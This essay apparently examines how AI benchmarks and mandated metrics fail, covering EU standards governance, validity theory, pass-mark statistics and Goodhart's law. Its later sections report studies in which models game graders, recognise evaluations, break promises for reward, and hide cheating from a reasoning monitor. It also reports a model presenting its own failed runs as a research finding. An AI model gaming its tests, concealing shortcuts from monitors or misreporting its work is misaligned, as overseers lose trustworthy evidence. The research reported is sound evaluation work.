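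Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that prescriptive metrics and uniform thresholds "cannot work", given the diversity of high-risk uses. Their argument is persuasive for a standard that has to cover exam marking, border control and skin cancer detection, but weaker for a standard about one use. They are also doubtful about narrower documents, but the ones they mention cover technical tasks (computer vision and natural language) rather than single uses. Computer vision includes finding melanomas and counting cars, so a standard for it faces much the same problem as a general one.

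A sector standard for melanoma apps used at home could go further and specify how common melanoma should be in the test, which skin tones to report separately, which doctors to compare the app with and how many false alarms to accept per cancer found. Dermatologists, patients and health services could supply facts that a general AI committee lacks, such as how long people wait for an appointment. They would have to revisit these choices when those facts changed.

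Even a sector committee would be deciding for people who do not sit on it. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about this problem in JTC 21, the joint committee that drafts the AI standards. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the work, and it wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

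The European Commission disputed this, citing a questionnaire by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But the Commission holds no official statistics, and the membership list it can see shows only which national body appointed each expert. The questionnaire results are behind a login. Outsiders therefore can't check who the "independents" work for.

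The Commission also argued that industry's central role is reasonable, because writing standards takes technical expertise and companies are the main users. That is a good reason to involve engineers when the committee defines intersection over union, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the standards system is ill-equipped for risks such as those AI poses to consumers. Time pressure has since narrowed participation further. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation ETUC, reports that the October 2025 acceleration package asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of experts who were already active.

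The legal dispute is about how early in the standard-setting process documents must be made public. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing finished harmonised standards, Euronews reported. The Commission maintains that drafts and minutes are different, because a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal lists it, and that releasing these documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho replied that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

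Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she asked the Commission to use its available means to encourage those bodies to be more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

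The Commission's review may not catch this kind of value judgement. The Commission says it checks that standards match the law's requirements but has no power to interfere with their technical content. If a draft standard required developers to report F1, the Commission could easily treat the implicit weighting in the formula as technical content.

There is still a good case for letting a committee fix the metric. When each provider chooses its own, the reasoning goes into documentation that patients and buyers may never see, and the provider has a commercial interest in the result. A published standard gives everyone the same text to criticise. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to a listed standard that falls short of the law. If a standard openly counted one missed cancer as equal to 100 false alarms, that weight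 might be imperfect, but it would be easier to challenge and correct than a dozen unwritten private ones.

This defence depends on the committee stating its choice and its reasons. A standard that prescribes F1 without explanation, after meetings with closed minutes, has most of the drawbacks of a private decision and imposes that decision on the whole market. A less ambitious rule could require each provider to publish how many false alarms it treats as equal to one missed cancer. This would be close to the recommendation by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues that providers document the value judgements in their metrics along with the scores. Providers would still choose the trade-off, but a clinic comparing two apps could see how their trade-offs differed.

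## Does the number measure what it is named for, and how much does a pass prove?

A committee can state its value judgements openly and choose a metric that reflects them, but the metric may still measure something other than what its name suggests. Psychologists and education researchers have worked on this problem for decades because they need to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and reading ability.

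### From a score to a decision

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, not of the test itself. For example, a written driving test may be good evidence that someone knows the road signs but poor evidence that they can park.

Michael Kane, another specialist in educational testing, treated the path from a score to a decision as an argument with separate steps. Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of the 1,000 harmful requests in a benchmark, and its developer concludes that it is safe to sell to schools. The argument needs four steps:

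- Scoring: whoever marked the answers correctly recognised which ones were refusals.
- Generalisation: a fresh set of similar requests would give about the same result.
- Extrapolation: refusing these requests predicts how the chatbot will behave in real conversations with pupils.
- Decision: that behaviour is safe enough for schools.

Statistics mostly help with generalisation. The other steps need different evidence, and people who look only at the score tend to skip them.

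Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this way of thinking to computing in a 2021 paper, *Measurement and Fairness*. They argued that many harms people attribute to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its measurement.

Researchers collect several kinds of evidence about validity. Four of them matter most for prescribed metrics.

| Kind of validity | General question | Question about the school chatbot |
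|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the important parts of the construct? | Do the requests include bullying and self-harm, or only weapons and drugs? |
| Criterion | Do scores agree with an outcome that people already trust? | Do chatbots with higher scores cause fewer incidents in schools? |
| Discriminant | Do scores differ from scores for other constructs? | Could a chatbot score well just by being better at reading comprehension? |
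| External | Does the result hold for other people, places and times? | Does the score hold for a 13-year-old who chats for an hour in slang? |

### What benchmarks leave out

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Twenty-nine experts read the papers and recorded how each benchmark defined, tested and scored its subject. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Most papers (78.2%) defined the property they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

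Two reviewers read a sample of 46 papers and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The percentages are therefore approximate, but more careful coding would probably not reverse the overall findings.

Gaps in what a benchmark covers can be hard to see. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics exam that bans calculators. AIME's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so, as Bean and colleagues point out, a high score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. A rule that prescribed such a benchmark for "mathematical ability" would leave part of that ability untested, even though every question is sound.

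Safety benchmarks have larger gaps. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined 210 of them:

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Test only for risks that the designers had defined in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Use isolated, single-turn exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Ground their definitions in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
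| Specify which risks they cover and leave out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguish between levels of harm | 36 | 17% |

Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative trends, but the pass/fail figure is worrying for anyone who wants to set a pass mark. If a benchmark doesn't measure severity, a chatbot that insults one user in a hundred gets the same score as one that helps one user in a hundred to build a weapon. Only 14 of the 36 benchmarks that did grade harm gave a principled reason for their grades.

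The 38% figure does not measure how good the benchmarks are, because a benchmark with a home-made definition of safety may still be good and an established framework may be wrong. But a regulator that mandated one of the other 131 benchmarks would make the benchmark designers' own idea of safety a legal requirement, perhaps without noticing.

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre raise similar concerns in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* They collected about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. Because they looked for criticism, their review shows the range of faults rather than how common each one is. They expect benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk under the AI Act, and they want benchmarks to meet the same demands for transparency and fairness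 as the AI models the benchmarks test.

Epoch AI, an outside research group that tracks AI progress, already publishes verdicts on individual benchmarks. In a batch announced in October, it verified one benchmark, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to reach a verdict on another four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### A bias test that tracks reasoning

A benchmark can cover its subject well while its scores mostly reflect something else. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested for this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended heavily on answer formatting, then compared how the other 48 ranked the models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the models similarly, and their rankings should differ from a reasoning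 benchmark's.

For BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, the result was nearly the reverse. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A correlation of 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. BBQ also produces a separate bias score, but developers report accuracy more often, and accuracy is often the only bias result they publish with a new commercial model.

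In another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, a model uses attributes such as race, gender, age and education to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The benchmark then checks whether the predictions differ between groups. Desai and colleagues found that it tracked knowledge more than bias, with more knowledgeable models doing worse. These models may show larger differences because they know more about real inequalities. If a law set a pass mark on this benchmark, a developer might pass more easily with a less informed model.

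When Desai and colleagues compared pairs of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, they also found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to produce similar rankings whatever they tested. So a "refusal" score partly measures how well a model does with that kind of judge.

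Safety benchmarks on the same subject often disagreed, especially for bias, refusal and detecting unsafe content, where many correlations were close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, because safety may have several parts that do not move together. But a law that required developers to report "a bias benchmark" would let them choose among tests that rank their models quite differently. Naming one benchmark would make the results comparable, but the ranking would depend on which one the committee picked.

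Researchers had suspected for some time that safety scores partly reflect general ability. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, found that many safety benchmarks ranked models much as a general capability score did. The title refers to the risk that a developer presents an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Desai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a newer set of models, on benchmarks including those for ethics and bias.

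A more capable model may be safer in some respects, for example because it gives fewer wrong answers about drug doses, so this correlation does not prove that a safety benchmark is useless. But a mandated score that rises with every new model provides little information about whether the developer did anything for safety. The analysis by Desai and colleagues also did not remove the effect of general ability, which could make many benchmarks look alike. Even so, tests for over-refusal, where a chatbot turns down harmless requests, stayed clearly separate from every capability they were compared with. A regulator could therefore ask for evidence of such separation before naming a benchmark.

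### Level on an index, 17 points apart at work

Criterion validity requires an outcome that people trust more than the test, and few such outcomes exist for AI systems. Epoch AI has produced one by giving models the work its own staff do.

In October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff marked the results against the rubric items they would use for a human colleague. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to automate the task. The two highest-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

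Epoch AI repeated the test in November with six newer models, and none met the employee standard (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They were nearly level on the index but 17 points apart on the work tasks, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 65%. A manager choosing between them by the index would have had little reason to prefer either.

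The comparison used only about a dozen tasks from a single employer, so some of the gap may come from the choice of tasks. A month earlier, the index was closer to the results at work, with GPT-6 Astra slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index and the two tied on the employer's work. An index built from many benchmarks can therefore be a decent guide to general capability and still miss a large difference in a particular job, which is usually the difference a buyer or regulator cares about.

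Hong and colleagues also warn that a score of 65% does not mean AI has covered 65% of the distance to doing the job, because models may be meeting the easier rubric items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An employer would reject that work, however many other rubric items it met. The average also leaves out a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt.

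Several factors may explain why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and they often set the difficulty to distinguish the newest models from older ones rather than to compare models with people. Developers also sometimes train for the test, and this problem grows when passing it becomes a legal requirement.

### How an 89% system passes a 90% test

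Suppose now that a benchmark measures exactly the right thing. A rule sets a pass mark of 90% on a 1,000-question test, and a system would get 89% of all such questions right in the long run. It should fail. On average it gets 890 right, but some test papers happen to suit it better than others. The standard deviation, which describes the typical size of this luck, is

√(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11) ≈ 10 questions.

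The system therefore needs to score only about one standard deviation above its average to pass, which happens about 17% of the time. If the developer gets five attempts, each with fresh questions, the chance of failing all of them is about 0.83⁵, or 40%, so the system passes at least once about 60% of the time.

How much a pass proves depends on the mix of systems being tested and how many attempts each one gets. Suppose that half the systems on the market have a true rate of 89% and half have 91%. If each system gets one attempt, about 84% of those that pass are the 91% kind. If each gets up to five attempts, this falls to about 62%, not much better than the 50% before testing.

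A regulator can allow for luck by requiring a higher score than the true rate it wants. A system with a true rate of exactly 90% would get 916 or more questions right less than 5% of the time, so a score of 916 is fairly strong evidence that the true rate is above 90%.

| True rate | Gets 900 in one attempt | Gets 900 at least once in five | Gets 916 in one attempt | Gets 916 at least once in five |
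|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 17% | 60% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 90% | 53% | 98% | 5% | 22% |
| 91% | 88% | over 99% | 27% | 80% |
| 92% | 99% | over 99% | 70% | over 99% |

A 91% system meets the standard the regulator had in mind, but under the stricter mark it would fail its first attempt almost three times in four. A longer test would reduce both errors. Telling an 89% system from a 90% one, with at most a 5% chance of error in each direction, takes about 10,000 questions.

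A test with many questions can also have only a few that count towards a given metric. The earlier melanoma app caught 18 of 20 cancers among 10,000 users, but only the 20 people with cancer count towards its sensitivity, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%.

Few benchmark papers report any of this. Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of safety benchmarks acknowledged uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer, which does not help a regulator decide whether 903 correct answers are enough.

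A system that always gives the same answers gets the same score each time it retakes the same 1,000 questions. With fresh questions, its score can vary by chance, so each retake is another opportunity to pass. Developers can also test five versions of a model, or five wordings of its instructions, and submit the best, which the regulator sees as one attempt. A rule that limits official retakes therefore does little unless it also covers these trial runs or an outside tester holds the questions.

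NIST has worked on the related problem of reporting uncertainty correctly. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose a type of model that researchers in other fields already use. It estimates each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty from all the answers together. They demonstrated it on 22 language models and three common benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, it gives narrower confidence intervals than simple averaging in many cases, but requires extra assumptions about the data.

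The method reveals differences that an average hides. The models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple data tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table questions, they were fairly consistent on any given question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic questions, their answers to the same question changed more often from one run to the next. A developer who could rerun a test until it passed would therefore gain more from the logic set.

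NIST also found that some pairs of models differed significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider class of questions the benchmark represents. If a law uses a benchmark to judge performance on that wider class, its pass mark needs a larger margin for chance.

### What no failures in 1,000 trials can show

Many of the harms that matter most are rare, so it is useful to know how often a failure could still happen when a test finds none. If a system fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. After *n* trials with no failures, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

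At 95% confidence, a chatbot with a perfect score on 1,000 harmful requests could still fail on up to 0.3% of such requests. If people send it a million of them in a year, that is up to 3,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test does not show that. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 with one failure.

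People who want a harmful answer can also keep asking. If a chatbot fails on 0.3% of requests and each try is independent, someone who asks 1,000 times has a 95% chance of at least one failure. For a harm that needs only one success, such as getting instructions for a weapon, even an excellent score on single requests gives little reassurance.

Test sets are also often smaller than they look. Designers may write 50 templates and fill each with 20 names or phrasings to make 1,000 prompts. If a model treats every version of a template the same way, the test contains only 50 independent trials, and the rule of three gives a limit of 6% rather than 0.3%. Bean and colleagues found that 47.5% of benchmarks used synthetic examples to increase their size.

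The number of failures people meet also depends on how often they make each kind of request. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of requests the model did not refuse on each topic by that topic's share of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Topic | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real conversations | Estimated unrefused requests per million |
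|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The last column applies the formula to the first two, and its values for violence and sexual content differ from the products that Yu and colleagues print. The model failed about three times as often on sexual content as on hate in the benchmark, but about 130 times as often in the estimate for real use. The estimates are rough because they assume that people's real requests are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's. They also count failures without weighing their severity, and one unrefused request about self-harm may matter more than many about sex.

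### Test questions unlike real use

More trials make a result more precise, but they cannot correct a test that asks the wrong questions. Suppose a chatbot refuses 99% of harmful requests when people make them bluntly and 80% when they work up to them over a long conversation. A benchmark contains only blunt requests, while in real use 30% of harmful requests come gradually. The true refusal rate is then

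0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 80% = 93.3%.

The benchmark score would be 99%, with a margin of error of 0.6 points on 1,000 questions and 0.02 points on a million. The larger test would make the developer much more confident in the score, but it would still be almost six points too high.

This is a failure of external validity, and it can affect the 68% of safety benchmarks that use single-turn exchanges, as well as benchmarks that contain only known risks. A perfect score on 1,000 known attacks sets no limit on how often a model fails against attacks outside the test. The rule of three cannot provide that limit because it applies only to requests like the ones in the test.

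Engineers often allow for such gaps with a margin, and Yu and colleagues suggest that AI evaluators do the same. They would treat a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and add an allowance for whatever the test missed. The allowance is a good idea, but the lower bound does not always hold. A benchmark of the hardest known attacks may well produce more failures per request than ordinary use does, and Yu and colleagues' own adjustment for how common each topic is reflects this. Whether a benchmark overstates or understates the risk depends on how its questions differ from real ones, so someone has to study real use before choosing the size or even the direction of the margin.

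Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. Its prompts include open disclosures, hints, role-play and multi-turn conversations. They weighted the results by surveys of how common each problem is among teenagers, by severity, and by estimates of how many teenagers use each company's chatbot. In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of cases. But because far more teenagers use ChatGPT, the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol.

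A pass mark on the failure rate would treat those two models identically. That may be right for a worried parent choosing between them, and wrong for a regulator who wants to know where better responses would help the most people. The estimates are also rough. They rest on assumptions about how often teenagers ask for this kind of advice, and the language model that graded the responses agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of the 30 answers the expert checked.

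The more reliable remedy is to draw test questions from real conversations, which Yu and colleagues also recommend while acknowledging the privacy problems. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling, the simplest protection against a lopsided set of questions. A new product has no real conversations before release, so its first test has to use those from an earlier or similar product, and the developer then has to argue that the new users will behave like that product's users.

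## Why does a measure degrade when it becomes a target?

Even a well-designed test can lose its value once a lot depends on the result. An economist studying the money supply and a psychologist studying public programmes such as schools both described this problem in the 1970s.

### Goodhart's remark and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. There are several ways to count money, and each country tended to target the count that had tracked incomes most reliably. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and incomes had broken down, most severely for the counts that central banks had targeted.

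That year, the British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The remark appears in his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). In a later account, reposted on a central banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper theory. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

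The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion independently. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor (quoted in full in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The claim about distortion goes further than Goodhart's remark. For example, in a school programme in Texarkana, contractors earned money when pupils' test scores rose, and they taught the answers to questions from the final test. The scores stopped showing what the pupils had learned, and the pupils also lost lessons they could have spent learning something else.

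### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a metric can diverge from the goal behind it. The AI examples in this table are illustrations.

| Mechanism | What happens | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also selects for luck and other errors in the score | A company tests 20 versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the best score, which was partly lucky |
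| Extremal | The score and the goal go together in the ordinary range but not at extreme values | Chatbots that refuse more harmful requests tend to be safer, but one that refuses nearly everything suspicious won't tell a parent which dose of a medicine is dangerous |
| Causal | Somebody raises the score without changing what used to make it high | Accurate chatbots happen to cite more sources, so a developer trains a chatbot to add citations, and its accuracy stays the same |
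| Adversarial | Somebody with a different goal takes advantage of the metric | A developer who wants to pass cheaply trains on copies of the official test questions |

The mechanisms often occur together. Only the adversarial one needs a second party whose interests differ from the regulator's, so a metric can fail even if everyone involved is honest. AI regulation always involves such a party, because the company that has to pass the test also builds the system.

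The regressional mechanism is the easiest to calculate. Suppose that

score = true quality + noise

where noise is everything that moves the score without reflecting quality, such as lucky questions. Suppose also that quality and noise are independent and vary across systems in the same bell-shaped way, with equal variance. A system scores 3 points above average. Those 3 points are its advantage in quality plus its luck, and since the two vary in the same way, neither is a more likely source than the other. On average each contributes half, so the system is probably only 1.5 points above average in quality.

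With unequal variances, the formula is

expected quality above average = score above average × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

The same system is probably 2.4 points better than average if the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of quality, but only 0.6 points better if the variance of the noise is four times the variance of quality.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that nobody can avoid this effect with an inexact metric, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. These views are compatible because, although high scores will always overstate performance, a regulator who knows roughly how noisy the test is can calculate by how much. If the noise is equally large for every system, the highest-scoring system is still the most likely to be the best, so noise alone doesn't make the metric useless. The correction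 fails when a developer trains on the test questions, because this inflates the score by an amount the regulator doesn't know.

### Effort follows the reward

A metric can also do harm while it stays accurate. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled this in 1991 with an employee who has several tasks. If the tasks compete for the employee's effort and the employer rewards only one of them, the employee puts less effort into the others.

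Suppose the company behind the school chatbot has 10 engineers working on safety. Some improve how the chatbot refuses blunt harmful requests, and the rest improve how it handles long conversations in which a pupil gradually reveals distress. The first few engineers on a task achieve the most, so let the benefit to pupils from each task be the square root of the number of engineers on it. If the company values the tasks equally, it puts five engineers on each, and the total benefit is √5 + √5 ≈ 4.5.

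Now a law sets a pass mark for blunt requests only. Passing matters so much to the company that it values progress on that task three times as highly as before, and its best choice is to put nine engineers on blunt requests and one on long conversations. The regulator sees a real improvement, because the chatbot has become better at refusing blunt requests, but the benefit to pupils falls to √9 + √1 = 4.

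Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an employer can't measure an important task, it may be better to reward the measurable one less. For a regulator, that is a reason to require companies to report a metric rather than reach a pass mark. But the result assumes that the tasks compete for a fixed amount of effort. If the law leads the company to hire four more engineers and it divides the larger team in the same 9:1 proportion, the total benefit rises to about 4.7, slightly better than before the law. Work on one task may also help with the other.

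Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, then science, art and physical education count for nothing. Manheim argues that even a rough measure of the neglected subjects can add a lot, because it removes the pressure to drop them completely.

### Leaked questions and lucky submissions

Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the web, where public benchmarks are also posted. When test questions or close copies of them get into the training data, a model can answer from memory. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen by accident. Suppose a system correctly answers 85% of the questions it hasn't seen and all of the leaked ones. If a third of the questions have leaked, it scores 90%, enough to meet a 90% pass mark.

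Training on questions that resemble the test can also raise scores a great deal. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking that AI companies watch closely. The researchers trained a model several times with the same training budget, varying the share of training data that came from the site. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar questions, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% with none of this data to 49.9% when it made up 70% of the mix. Performance on other tasks improved little, so this is close to a pure case of gaming, even though nobody leaked an answer.

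Singh and colleagues also found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. Their data covered about 2 million votes and 243 models, and they counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

To test how much luck affects a score, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The margin of error was roughly 20 points either way. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

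LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the two copies overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. It added that any company may submit as many versions as the site has capacity for. The first point is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the best of many results almost always benefits from noise, while a single result is as likely to be too low as too high. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same ranking. That is a reason to be careful with their claims about favouritism, but it matters less for the experiment with identical copies.

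The rules have since improved. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, companies may still test several private versions, but a pre-release score stays "preliminary" until the model has collected enough fresh votes. Fresh votes remove the advantage of a lucky score, because a version that won by chance is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. A regulator could do the same by retesting every system that passes. However, companies can still use the private tests to learn what voters like.

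### Models that respond to the grader

Some diesel cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to. Language models can develop similar behavior without anyone intending it. Developers improve them partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

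*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that, during such training, one model became more likely to mention in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The model also increasingly followed hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon recognises evaluations much more often than Google's earlier models, and *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, finds mixed evidence on whether this changes its results. If it does, the test no longer predicts behaviour in real use, even if its designers thought the questions were realistic.

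In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish a model that does what its developers want from one that does what it expects the grader to reward. Ordinary tests can't do this, because the two models behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

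They ran this on two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from early and late in the same reinforcement learning run:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing | Broke its promise when they described a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. These versions had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that the public used. The experiment still shows the effect that grading pressure can have on its own. Højmark and colleagues found a similar effect in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, and a version with extra training in cheating on coding tests shifted by 86.

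This is a problem for mandated benchmarks, because their scoring method normally has to be public. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. A regulator using an honesty benchmark might see only that figure.

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described a case in which the measure was a model's written reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

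- Words about cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of cheating are a fair count of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This is one small run, but it illustrates the mechanism well, because the penalty acted on the evidence of cheating and left the cheating in place. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google does not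 penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Defences and their costs

Test designers can make gaming harder in several ways, most of which Manheim reviews. Each has a drawback, usually a loss of transparency (whether outsiders can check the test) or comparability (whether two scores mean the same thing).

Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training on them, and scores remain comparable because every developer faces the same questions. But outsiders can't judge whether the questions are good. It would help somewhat if an independent panel read the questions and the regulator published a sample.

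Tests also become less secret over time. Manheim notes that people infer what a test contains as results come out, and that officials whose own performance depends on the results may leak it. AI testing has a more basic problem, because if a model runs on the developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there. Singh and colleagues note that companies that host their own models for Chatbot Arena can collect every question visitors ask them. A secret test therefore works properly only if the tester runs the model on its own machines, or if the developer credibly promises not to keep the questions.

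With rotation, the tester regularly replaces the questions. The old ones can be published after use so that anyone can check them, and leaked questions soon become worthless. However, scores become harder to compare from year to year. If systems averaged 88% last year and 92% this year, they may have improved or the questions may have become easier. School examiners deal with this by repeating a few questions each year, but they have to keep those questions secret. Rotation also gives little protection against developers who train on the style of the questions, which they will do if they expect the style to stay the same.

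Random sampling can be fully transparent. A regulator could publish a bank of 100,000 questions, along with the rule for drawing 1,000 of them after a developer submits its system. The developer could train on the whole bank, but if the bank covers the subject thoroughly, that may amount to teaching the system the subject. If the bank is narrow, the system could memorise the answers instead. The protection therefore depends on how large and varied the bank is, and good questions are expensive to write.

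Scores also become somewhat less comparable, because systems answer different questions. Two systems that would both get 90% of the full bank right will typically differ by about 1.3 points on separate draws of 1,000 questions. The regulator could avoid this by giving every system in a round the same questions.

**Several metrics** help most when gaming one worsens the score on another. A developer can raise a chatbot's refusal rate by making it refuse more of everything, but a second metric that counts refusals of harmless requests would expose this. Adding metrics does not help if the same trick raises all of them. As Manheim observes, testing pupils in more subjects does not stop cheating if they cheat on every test, and each new metric needs its own check for loopholes. Using several metrics may improve transparency, since readers see more of the system, but it makes systems harder to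 compare, because one may score better on refusals and another on harmless requests. Combining the metrics into one score restores a ranking but hides how each is weighted, as F1 does.

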